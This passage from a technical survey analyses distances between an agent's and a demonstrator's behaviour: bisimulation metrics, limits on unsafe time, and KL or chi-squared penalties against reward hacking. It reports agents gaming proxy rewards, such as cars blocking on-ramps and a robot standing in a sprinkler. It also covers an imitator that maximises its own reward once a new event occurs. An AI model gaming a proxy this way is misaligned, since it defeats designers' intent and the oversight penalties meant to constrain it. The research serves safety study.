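The ground cost c is usually the difference in immediate reward, |r(s) − r(t)|. W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, with d as its ground cost. This makes the definition circular, so d must be a *fixed point*, a table of distances that the formula leaves unchanged. Ferns and colleagues find it by starting with every distance at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly.

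Suppose a robot is standing on either a dry ledge or a wet one. Its next step lands it in a pit with probability 10% from the dry ledge and 30% from the wet one, and otherwise on solid ground. It then stays where it landed. The reward is −1 in the pit and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9.

| Pair of states | Round 1 | Round 2 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and pit | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Dry ledge and wet ledge | 0 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
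| Dry ledge and ground | 0 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Wet ledge and ground | 0 | 0.027 | 0.27 |

In round 1, only the immediate rewards count. The rewards for the ground and the pit differ by 1, so their distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The ledges have the same reward, so their distance is 0. In round 2, turning the dry ledge's next states into the wet ledge's means moving 20% of the probability from the ground to the pit. Multiplying that by the round-1 distance gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and multiplying by γ = 0.9 gives a new distance of 0.018 between the ledges. The distance between the ground and the pit rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

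If rewards differ by at most 1, each distance is within γⁿ of its final value after n rounds. The distance between the ground and the pit is off by exactly that much after two rounds, since 1 − 0.19 = 0.9². Getting within 0.01 takes 44 rounds, and each round requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states.

The ledges have the same reward, so the ground cost between them is 0. The metric still places them 0.18 apart, because one leads to the pit more often.

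### What a small distance guarantees

Let V(s) be the average reward per step that the process expects after starting in s, with later steps counting for less. The metric limits how much this value can differ between two states:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof follows the same rounds as the calculation:

1. By definition, V(s) = (1 − γ) · r(s) + γ · (average of V over the next states).
2. Take any plan that pairs the next states of s with those of t. The two averages of V can't differ by more than the plan's average of |V(s′) − V(t′)|.
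3. Estimate V from zero in rounds, just like d. If the bound holds in one round, the average in step 2 is at most the cost of the plan. The cheapest plan costs W_d, so the bound also holds in the next round, and it carries over to the limit.

On the ledges, V is −0.09 for the dry one and −0.27 for the wet one. The gap is 0.18, exactly the distance.

The bound holds for the reward that defines the ground cost. The same three steps also work for other rewards, but only those whose values at any two states differ by at most c. If the wet ledge is also a flower bed that the designer wants kept intact, the metric does not bound the damage to the flowers.

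### One policy instead of the worst action

When there are several actions, Ferns and colleagues compute the right-hand side for each one and take the largest result. Castro's *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an example of how pessimistic this is. In one state, action a earns a reward of K at every step and action b earns nothing. In another, the rewards are swapped. An agent can earn K per step from either state, yet the distance between them is K, the maximum possible. Castro accepts this pessimism for guaranteeing safe behavior but finds it too restrictive for many other purposes.

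Castro's alternative is the *on-policy* metric, which uses the average reward and the distribution of next states under one policy, so the value bound holds for that policy. It suits imitation because the agent and the demonstrator each have a policy, and fixing the policy turns the environment into a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on the current one.

Averaging can hide risk, however. Suppose a policy always earns 0 in one state, and wins or loses 1 with equal probability in another, depending on which action it picks. The average rewards are equal, so the immediate difference is 0. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes averaging the difference over pairs of actions instead, which gives 1. But if the two actions are drawn independently, the second state is also at distance 1 from itself, since two draws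 differ by 2 half the time. This would be unsound as an imitation distance, because a perfect copy of a demonstrator who varies their actions would not score 0.

### Pairing two behaviors without looking ahead

Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) show in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* that the formula used so far to compare states also compares whole processes, which may have different sets of states. They prove that the metric is the least average cost of coupling two Markov chains through time, provided that the coupling is *bicausal*, meaning that neither chain's next state may depend on the other's later states.

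For example, suppose a demonstrator rides straight to a fork and tosses a coin there to decide whether to go 1 m left or 1 m right. The agent tosses its coin one step earlier, so it is already 1 cm to the chosen side when it reaches the fork. We can pair each whole run of the agent with an equally likely run of the demonstrator that is 1 cm away at the fork and identical afterwards. Without discounting, the total distance between paired runs is only 1 cm.

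That pairing depends on the future, because it matches an agent leaning left with a demonstrator whose coin, still in the air, will come up "left". A bicausal coupling can't use the future result, so half the time the two end up 2 m apart, and the expected total distance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 m. The difference matters to a supervisor with a stop button, who can tell at the fork where the agent is going but not where the demonstrator is going.

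*Bicausal Optimal Transport for Markov Chains via Dynamic Programming* (2020) proves that the best such coupling needs to depend only on the two current states. Calo and colleagues therefore write the whole problem as a linear program over one table. Each entry is the share of time in which the first chain moves from x to x′ while the second moves from y to y′.

### Scores on the square

The factor 1 − γ turns the total cost into an average per step. As γ approaches 1, early steps lose their extra weight, and the metric becomes the long-run average cost of the best coupling. *Optimal Transport for Stationary Markov Chains via Policy Iteration* (2020) studies undiscounted couplings of this kind. The table shows the results for the four imperfect agents on the square under three ground costs.

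| Agent | Difference in reward (−100 in the drop, 0 elsewhere) | 1 for any two different places | Distance in meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop agent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Lay-by agent | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anticlockwise agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Shuttling agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In the first column, every coupling gives the same average difference in reward because the demonstrator's reward is always 0. The drop agent spends 1% of its time in X, where its reward differs from the demonstrator's by 100, so its average difference is 1. The other agents never enter X.

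In the other two columns, the drop and lay-by agents can each be coupled with the demonstrator so that their states match except at X or L. No other coupling gives a smaller distance, because at any moment a coupling is also a transport plan between the two state distributions. The metric therefore cannot be smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance on states with the same ground cost.

The anticlockwise and shuttling agents move deterministically after the start, so the coupling can only determine which starting places are paired. If the anticlockwise agent and the demonstrator both start at A, they are together for two steps, at A and C, and at opposite corners for the other two. The average is 0.5 under the second cost and 1.41 × ½ = 0.71 m under the third. If they start at neighboring corners, they never meet, and the average is 1 under either cost. The shuttling agent has the same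 averages.

Coupling through time thus detects when an agent travels in the wrong direction, which no distance between state distributions can do. Comparing transitions also detects this, as an earlier section showed.

The metric does less for safety. The reward-based cost singles out the drop agent but gives a perfect score to the agent that never finishes the job. The second cost doesn't distinguish a fall from a detour, and distance in meters again ranks the fall as closer. Adding the first two costs gives 1.01, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5, a ranking that most designers would accept. But the designer has to specify that the drop is bad, and roughly how bad. A designer who can do that could also penalize falls directly, and imitation is mostly for tasks whose reward nobody can write down.

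The formula's future term adds little here because someone always lifts the agent out of X. If nobody did, the drop agent would eventually stay in X permanently, and its score under the second cost would rise to 1. Total variation between the occupancy measures would also rise to 1, because an occupancy measure already counts all the time an agent spends in the states its mistakes lead to.

The metric adds a distance between single states, such as the two ledges, that reflects the risk of a fall before one happens. A designer could use it as the ground cost of another distance, so that standing on the wet ledge lowers the agent's reward even in runs where it doesn't slip. The designer would still need a source for the 10% and 30% probabilities, and estimates from recordings without a fall would put both at zero.

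### Comparing the demonstrator's actions instead of rewards

If there is no reward, something else has to supply the immediate difference between states. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use actions. Their *policy similarity metric* counts two states as close if the best policy acts alike in both and goes on acting alike afterwards:

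d(s, t) = (difference between π(·|s) and π(·|t)) + γ · W_d(next states from s, next states from t)

The difference between two action distributions is measured by total variation for discrete actions and by the distance between their average actions for continuous ones. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) gives a variant of the metric that accepts any immediate distance, including those based on rewards or actions.

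Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle at the right moment. The agents learned by imitation from 18 versions of the game and then played 268 others, with the obstacle and the floor in new positions. All the agents in the table trained on randomly altered images, and two also learned features that reflect a metric. The table gives the percentage of new versions each agent solved, averaged over 100 runs.

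| Metric behind the features | Training versions spread widely | Bunched together | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| On-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Bisimulation made results worse because it matched states equally far from the start of the run, although the right action depends on the distance to the obstacle. Policy similarity matched states at the same distance from the obstacle.

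How the agents learned their features mattered as much as the metric. The two agents in the table used different methods. When both used the bisimulation agent's method, bisimulation scored higher in the first column, 41.4 to 17.5. When both used the policy similarity agent's method, policy similarity scored higher, 87.0 to 23.1.

The metric also comes with a guarantee for an agent that, in a new environment, always copies the best action from the most similar known state. The agent's total discounted disagreement with the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between its starting state and that state's match. The disagreement can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is only useful for distances below 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100.

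For imitation, the natural step is to replace the best policy with the demonstrator's. An imperfect demonstrator might be good enough, since the features in the jumping game still worked well when the policy used to compute the metric chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time.

On the square, though, this choice makes the metric miss the fall. If the demonstrator would walk on to D from C, L or X, then all three places have the same action and the same future, so the distance between them is 0. With this metric as ground cost, the drop agent gets a perfect score. X would be at a positive distance from C and L if the demonstrator would stop there and call for help, but the recordings contain no visit to X. The demonstrator's actions can indicate danger only where the demonstrator reacts to it in a recorded state, for instance by slowing down near an edge.

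### D-BOT, an imitation method built on the metric

Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, turned the distance between two chains into a training method called D-BOT. For imitation it needs only pairs of consecutive states from the demonstrator, without actions, and a ground cost. It works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Sample transitions from the demonstrator and from the agent, and use them to solve the linear program for the best bicausal coupling. The solution includes prices, which measure how the distance would change if the agent made a given move slightly more often.
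3. Turn the prices into a reward for each of the agent's moves.
4. Hold this reward fixed and train the policy by reinforcement learning until it stops improving. Then go back to step 2.

The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r(s, s′) = Σₓ λ(x|s) · α(x, s, s′)

where λ(x|s) is the share of the agent's time at s that the coupling pairs with the demonstrator being at x, and α is the price of the move in that pairing. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign. By its own gradient formula, an agent that maximized that version would move away from the demonstrator.)

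The method relies on the envelope theorem. At the best coupling, small changes to the coupling don't affect the distance, so only the change in the agent's behavior matters. The program can therefore take the gradient directly from the dual variables. The gradient is exact only if step 2 finds the true optimum, and stopping early biases the reward.

The imitation test used a chain of five states. The agent could go left, go right, stay, or jump back to the start, and the result of each move was random. The demonstrator usually or always went right. The ground cost was 0 between identical states and 1 between different states, as in the middle column for the square.

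D-BOT steadily reduced both its bisimulation distance from the demonstrator and the KL divergence between their policies. When the demonstrator's choices were partly random, it outperformed PW-DICE, the Wasserstein method from an earlier section, and IOSTOM, which matches transitions.

Calo and colleagues conclude that D-BOT captures structure that occupancy measures of single states can't. The comparison supports this only weakly. IOSTOM matches transitions, so the limits of single-state measures don't explain its result. IOSTOM is also offline, while D-BOT keeps sampling from its current policy. In addition, one of the two measures used in the comparison is the distance that D-BOT minimizes.

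The main obstacle to using D-BOT on real tasks is the size of its coupling table, which has an entry for every combination of two current and two next states. Five states need 625 entries, and 300 states need 8.1 billion. Calo and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred states, which is far too few for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Replacing the table with neural networks might help, but the researchers expect stable training to be difficult.

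### Learned metrics can collapse

Other researchers already approximate the metric with neural networks. They use it to help an agent with a known reward ignore irrelevant detail, not to compare an agent with a demonstrator. A network turns each observation into features, and training makes the distance between two observations' features match the right-hand side of the bisimulation formula.

In theory, bisimulation metrics solve the problem that discriminators had with irrelevant blocks. The original bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to two images that differ only in something that affects neither the reward nor the rest of the task.

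The same property becomes a weakness when rewards are rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that no on-policy distance can exceed a constant (1 with the weights used here) times the largest difference in average reward between two states. If every state the agent visits has the same reward, all distances between those states are zero, and the network learns to give every observation the same features. On the square with −100 in the drop, this happens to any agent that never falls, so its features could no longer distinguish A from C.

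The distances can also fail in the opposite way and grow without limit. The training target includes a learned prediction of the next features, so if the predictions are always slightly too far apart, each increase in the distances raises the next target, which increases the distances again.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong produced both problems in experiments and tested remedies. They made a pole-balancing task harder by rewarding the agent only within 1% of the usual range of angles. An earlier method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), failed on this task until they capped the size of the features. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the agent also needed a bonus for entering situations it predicted badly. They warn that discarding information that seems irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent hasn't met.

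Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prevent the collapse in another way. They replace the actual reward with a random draw from a predicted distribution whose spread never falls to zero. They prove that this keeps distances positive on average even where every reward is zero. The proof relies on the noise in the draws, which separates harmless states as readily as dangerous ones.

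The metric's own contribution is also in doubt. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods with two that use no metric, on 370 combinations of task and distraction. A metric method performed best in each of the two main groups of tasks, but the methods without a metric were strong competitors. The best method on tasks without images owed its success largely to predicting its own next features and rescaling them, rather than to the metric. When the metric loss alone trained the features, it helped only marginally in filtering out distractions.

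### Almost nobody has tested exploitation

D-BOT's chain is the only experiment described here in which an agent learned to lower its bisimulation distance from a demonstrator. The chain offered no shortcut like pushing the bottle without the stick, and the researchers measured how close the agent came to the demonstrator but didn't check whether it did anything a designer would reject. Nobody has tested a bisimulation distance in the way that revealed flaws in the alignment scores.

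Under a reward-based ground cost, an agent that stands at A forever is at distance zero from the demonstrator on the square. A learned metric that has collapsed would give every agent a perfect score.

The nearest evidence comes from language models. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes training tool-using agents to behave more consistently. Its measure is the sum of disagreements between the actions of two independent runs of the same agent from the same starting point, with less weight on later steps. A language classifier scores each pair of actions as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. A network learns to predict the total, and the agent earns more reward when the total is low.

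This reward compares the agent with itself instead of with a demonstrator, so an agent can match perfectly by always giving the same useless answer. Abichandani and colleagues note that a consistent agent may consistently fail. In their experiments, though, progress on the tasks rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and variation between runs fell in seven.

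## Which distances limit rare unsafe behavior?

The drop agent is close to a careful demonstrator on several of the distances so far, yet it falls once every 25 laps. For most distances, a few lines of algebra give an upper limit on how much time an agent can spend somewhere dangerous, given its distance from the demonstrator. The limit is less reassuring when the designer can only estimate the distance, or also gives the agent something else to maximize.

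### From a distance to a share of time

Call some set of states unsafe. Let p be the share of time the demonstrator spends there, and q the agent's share.

For an f-divergence, sort all the states into two groups, unsafe and safe. This coarser comparison can't increase the divergence, for the same reason that comparing state-action pairs can't bring out more differences than comparing trajectories. So if the full divergence is at most ε, then

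q · f(p/q) + (1 − q) · f((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε

and the largest q that satisfies this is the limit.

Suppose the demonstrator is unsafe with probability p = 0.1% and the reverse KL is 0.01. The agent's probability q of being unsafe must then satisfy q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.01. At q = 0.816%, the first term is 0.00816 × log 8.16 = 0.0171 and the second is 0.99184 × log(0.99184/0.999) = −0.0071, which add up to 0.0100. A larger q would exceed the limit, so the agent is unsafe at most 0.82% of the time, about eight times as often as the demonstrator.

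Two stricter measures are useful here. The *chi-squared divergence* of the agent relative to the demonstrator is

χ² = Σ (Q − P)² / P

which is the f-divergence with f(u) = 1/u − 1. With only two groups it equals (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), so

q ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p))

In the example this is 0.001 + √(0.01 × 0.001 × 0.999), or 0.42%. The other measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio Q/P over all states. If it is ε, the agent's share of each state is at most e^ε times the demonstrator's, so q is at most e^ε · p.

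*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2022) defines total variation as the largest gap, over any set of states, between the share of time the agent spends there and the share the demonstrator does. If total variation is at most ε and the demonstrator spends a share p of its time in unsafe states, it follows directly that the agent's share q is at most p + ε.

The table gives the agent's largest possible share of unsafe time when each distance is 0.01.

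| Distance | Demonstrator unsafe 0.1% of the time | One step in a million | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Forward KL | 1.35% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total variation | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Reverse KL | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.42% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 0.101% | 0.000101% | 0 |

A value of 0.01 is harder to reach for some of these distances than for others. For example, a small mismatch gives a chi-squared divergence about twice as large as either KL divergence. Doubling the chi-squared divergence to 0.02 raises its limit in the first column to 0.55%, which is still below the limit for reverse KL.

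The difference is larger in the other columns. As the demonstrator's accidents become rarer, the first three limits stay near or above 1%, while the last three keep falling. If the demonstrator is never unsafe, any finite value of the last three measures, even 1,000, means the agent is never unsafe either. The drop agent reaches the total variation limit exactly, since its distance is 0.01 and it spends 1% of its time in the drop.

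### A Wasserstein limit needs a margin

A small Wasserstein distance W doesn't limit unsafe time by itself, because an agent may have to move only slightly to reach danger. It does if the demonstrator keeps a margin. Choose a width δ, and let p_δ be the share of time the demonstrator spends inside the unsafe set or less than δ from it. Now take the cheapest plan for moving the agent's time onto the demonstrator's, and follow the agent's unsafe time:

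1. Some of it moves less than δ. It lands inside the margin, where the demonstrator spends only p_δ of its time, so this part is at most p_δ.
2. The rest moves at least δ. The whole plan costs W, so this part is at most W/δ.

Therefore

q ≤ p_δ + W/δ

and the designer can pick whichever δ gives the lowest limit. If W is 0.01 m and the demonstrator spends 0.1% of its time within 1 m of the danger, the agent is unsafe at most 1.1% of the time. With the same 0.1% but a margin of only 10 cm, the limit is 10.1%. With 1 cm it is 100.1%, which says nothing.

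On the square, the demonstrator never comes closer to X than 0.1 m. The drop agent's W of 0.001 m therefore limits its falls to 1%, which is its actual rate. The lay-by agent's W of 0.01 m gives a limit of 10%, although it never falls. A W of 0.1 m or more is compatible with an agent that is always in the drop.

A small W does not rule out frequent unsafe behavior when the demonstrator leaves no safety margin. If a painter works at the very edge of a scaffold, an agent that copies every movement 1 cm further out has a W of only 0.01 m but may spend all its time over the edge.

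The proof works for any ground cost, so a designer who knows about the danger can increase the cost between X and every other place. Setting it to at least 5 m would lower the limit to 0.2% for a W of 0.01 m. The same limit applies to a bisimulation distance between two behaviors, because it is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance with the same ground cost. ORCA's alignment score gives no such limit, because it ignores agent steps that are not matched to any demonstration frame.

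### Small shares add up over a long run

An agent that is unsafe 1.1% of the time takes 11 unsafe steps per 1,000 on average. If unsafe steps are independent, even the demonstrator, which is unsafe 0.1% of the time, has a 63% chance of taking at least one in 1,000 steps. An agent at the chi-squared limit of 0.42% has a 98.5% chance. If unsafe steps cluster together, fewer runs contain one, even when the overall share of unsafe steps is the same.

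Discounting can hide late accidents. With γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066% of the total, so that is the whole unsafe share of an agent that is certain to do something terrible at step 500 and only then. If the accident ends the run, an absorbing state makes it count for more, because the agent then stays in the unsafe set for all later steps.

Comparing whole trajectories addresses the question more directly. The formulas for the table still hold if p and q are the shares of runs with at least one unsafe step. But a small distance is much harder to achieve, because the forward KL between trajectories of 1,000 steps is 1,000 times the average KL between the action distributions. A total KL of 0.01 therefore requires an average of 0.00001 per step.

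### Measured distances guarantee less

All these limits assume that the designer knows the true distance or an upper bound on it, but a discriminator gives a lower bound. If a discriminator can't distinguish X from C, the drop agent appears to spend the same share of time in every state as the demonstrator, so the discriminator outputs D = ½ for every state and estimates the divergence as zero.

Transport plans such as PWIL's err in the safer direction, because they give an upper bound on the distance between the agent's behavior and the recorded demonstrations. To bound the distance to the demonstrator's behavior, the designer would have to add the distance between the recordings and that behavior, which is unknown.

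The demonstrator's share p is also uncertain. If none of 10,000 independent recorded steps is unsafe, p could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 then allows the agent a share of up to 0.2%, and a reverse KL of 0.01 allows up to 0.52%, instead of the zeros in the table.

Some theorems do bound the true distance. Ciosek proves one for deterministic demonstrators, who always take the same action in a given state. The agent earns 1 for every state-action pair in the recording and 0 for any other pair. This reward never changes during training, so it needs no discriminator. The argument has three steps:

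1. If the recording is long enough, it contains nearly everything the demonstrator usually does, so the demonstrator would earn almost 1 per step.
2. An agent that maximizes the reward earns at least as much, so it almost always acts as the demonstrator would.
3. Long stretches of agreement bring the agent's shares of time close to the demonstrator's.

The speed of the last step depends on the *mixing time* τ, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. With S states, guaranteeing a total variation of at most η requires a recording of at least 800 · S · τ³/η² steps, or more if the designer wants very high confidence. For six states, a mixing time of 10 and η = 0.01, that is 48 billion steps. The theorem also excludes demonstrators that repeat a fixed cycle, like the one on the square, though Ciosek thinks this condition could be removed.

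The method can't drop the assumption that the demonstrator is deterministic, because a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. In experiments on simulated bodies, Ciosek found that the method worked well with at most a few dozen recorded runs, but he measured total reward, not time spent behaving unsafely.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, in behavior cloning, the forward KL between the demonstrator's and the cloned policy's trajectories shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For six states, six actions and runs of 100 steps, the formula requires about three billion demonstrations to guarantee a forward KL of 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and most tasks should need far fewer. But with a requirement this large, a designer is unlikely to have a proof that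 covers rare accidents.

A guarantee from training can also stop holding when the environment changes. According to a lemma in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), if the outcome of each action shifts by at most ρ in total variation, the shares of time under a fixed policy shift by at most ρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 per step could move the shares by as much as 0.1, ten times the distance in the table.

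### Evidence from the worst runs

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) looked at the worst runs of agents trained with GAIL. They also tested risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which adds a term to GAIL's objective for the runs that the discriminator scores worst. The table gives the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which here is the average true reward over the worst 10% of runs.

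| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the demonstrator's on four of the five tasks, and RAIL's were better than GAIL's on all five. However, each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst tenth is only five runs.

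The finding that GAIL's worst runs are very poor also failed to replicate. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor runs, which didn't surprise them because the only randomness in these tasks comes from the policy. They also report an apparent error in one of RAIL's gradient formulas. Another objection is that RAIL compares the agent's worst runs with the demonstrator's average behavior, whereas their own method, RS-GAIL, compares them with the demonstrator's worst runs.

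A small distance between the agent's and demonstrator's occupancy measures isn't enough to limit the cost of the agent's worst runs. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the agent's average cost over the worst share α of runs can differ from the demonstrator's by ε/α or more. For example, suppose the agent matches the demonstrator except in 1% of runs, which cost 1 unit more. The average cost differs by only 0.01, but the average over the worst 1% can differ by a full unit.

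For their experiments, Lacotte and colleagues added random disturbances to four control tasks and used 100 demonstrations for each. These are the rewards for balancing a pole on a cart:

| Method | All runs | Worst 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
| RS-GAIL | 319 | 208 |
| GAIL with a Wasserstein critic | 275 | 30 |
| RS-GAIL with a Wasserstein critic | 282 | 59 |

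GAIL reached 89% of the demonstrator's average reward but only 37% in the worst runs. With a Wasserstein critic, the worst runs earned about a tenth of the demonstrator's reward. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that their small networks limited what the critic could represent, so the Wasserstein distance itself may not be the cause. On the other three tasks, the error ranges of RAIL and RS-GAIL overlap for the worst 30% of runs.

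Both studies support the concern that average reward can hide bad runs. Neither measured unsafe acts directly. An accident in one run in 1,000 would barely change an average over the worst 10% or 30% of runs.

### When the agent also has another reward

An agent that earns only an imitation reward has no particular reason to seek out the worst behavior a distance permits, but a second reward might give it one. Designers often train an agent on a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for what they want, and subtract a penalty for deviating from a trusted *base policy*, which replaces the demonstrator.

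*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* as optimizing a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In its traffic simulator example, the designer wants short journeys for everyone and uses average speed as the proxy. Self-driving cars trained on this proxy block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

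The definition also requires the proxy to have been reasonable to begin with, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's state-action pairs. Let r be this correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. If the agent does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a χ² of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations.

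The proof uses the same inequality as the chi-squared limit on unsafe time. Moving from the base policy to the agent changes the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. For unsafe time, the quantity is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For the theorem, the quantity is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r²).

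Chatbot developers commonly penalize the KL divergence between action distributions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence penalty on action distributions can rule out reward hacking in general. In their counterexample, one action leads permanently from a good state to a bad one. With γ = 0.99, the base policy takes this action 1% of the time and spends half its discounted time in each state. An agent that takes it 2% of the time has almost the same action distribution but spends about 67% of its discounted time in the bad state.

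The comparison of penalties covers five environments: traffic, pandemic, glucose, tomato and chatbot. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy puts more weight on the price of insulin than on the patient's health. In the tomato environment, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward. The table gives the true reward in each environment, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

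| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
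| Base policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

Every penalty prevented the disastrous results in the first row. On the glucose task, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. That switch mattered much more on the tomato task. On the pandemic task, the best penalty was KL on states alone, at −10.24.

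These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't see. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice. The paper's method, ORPO, estimates the divergence with a discriminator, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained agents.

The chatbot column has gaps because a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt can't change which prompts it receives, which makes the two comparisons the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the comparisons to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

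Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO's guarantee is weak if the true reward is the worst one consistent with the known correlation. They calculate that worst case exactly:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14. The two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new one doesn't certify any additional policy as better than the base. But it ranks the policies differently, and agents trained on it did better than ORPO's in the worst case on all five of the paper's environments. Liu and colleagues stress that accurate occupancy estimates are crucial. They also note that a correlation measured under the base policy doesn't constrain the true reward in states that policy never visits, so the reward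 there could be arbitrarily bad.

### How a KL penalty lets rare acts grow

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the ideal policy under a reverse KL penalty. That policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. A response with probability zero stays at zero, but a rare one can become common. Suppose the base policy gives a response one time in a million and all other responses earn the same reward. The rare response's probability rises to about 2% if it earns 10β more than the others, and to 99.8% if it earns 20β more.

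Whether this causes trouble depends on how often the proxy makes large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if large errors are rare enough (*light-tailed*), weakening the KL penalty can raise true usefulness without limit. If they are too common (*heavy-tailed*), some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base policy.

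Suppose the proxy overrates one response in a million by 1,000 points. Giving that response 1% of the time gains 10 points and adds 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the proxy also overrates one response in a trillion by a million points, giving that response 1% of the time gains 10,000 points and adds 0.22. The chi-squared divergences in these two cases are about 100 and 100 million, respectively. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails.

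### Staying close to a model of the demonstrator

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate the trusted demonstrator, rather than the demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this badly weakens the penalty. Reverse KL has no triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the demonstrator, while the agent's KL from the demonstrator is infinite. Suppose the demonstrator never does something dangerous and the imitator gives it a 0.5% chance. The forward KL from demonstrator to imitator is only 0.005. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL of 0 from the imitator and an infinite KL from the demonstrator.

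Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator and trusts shorter programs more. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well. Build another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on maximizes the agent's reward.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the new program is only slightly longer, say by Δ bits. The imitator therefore gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight.
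3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
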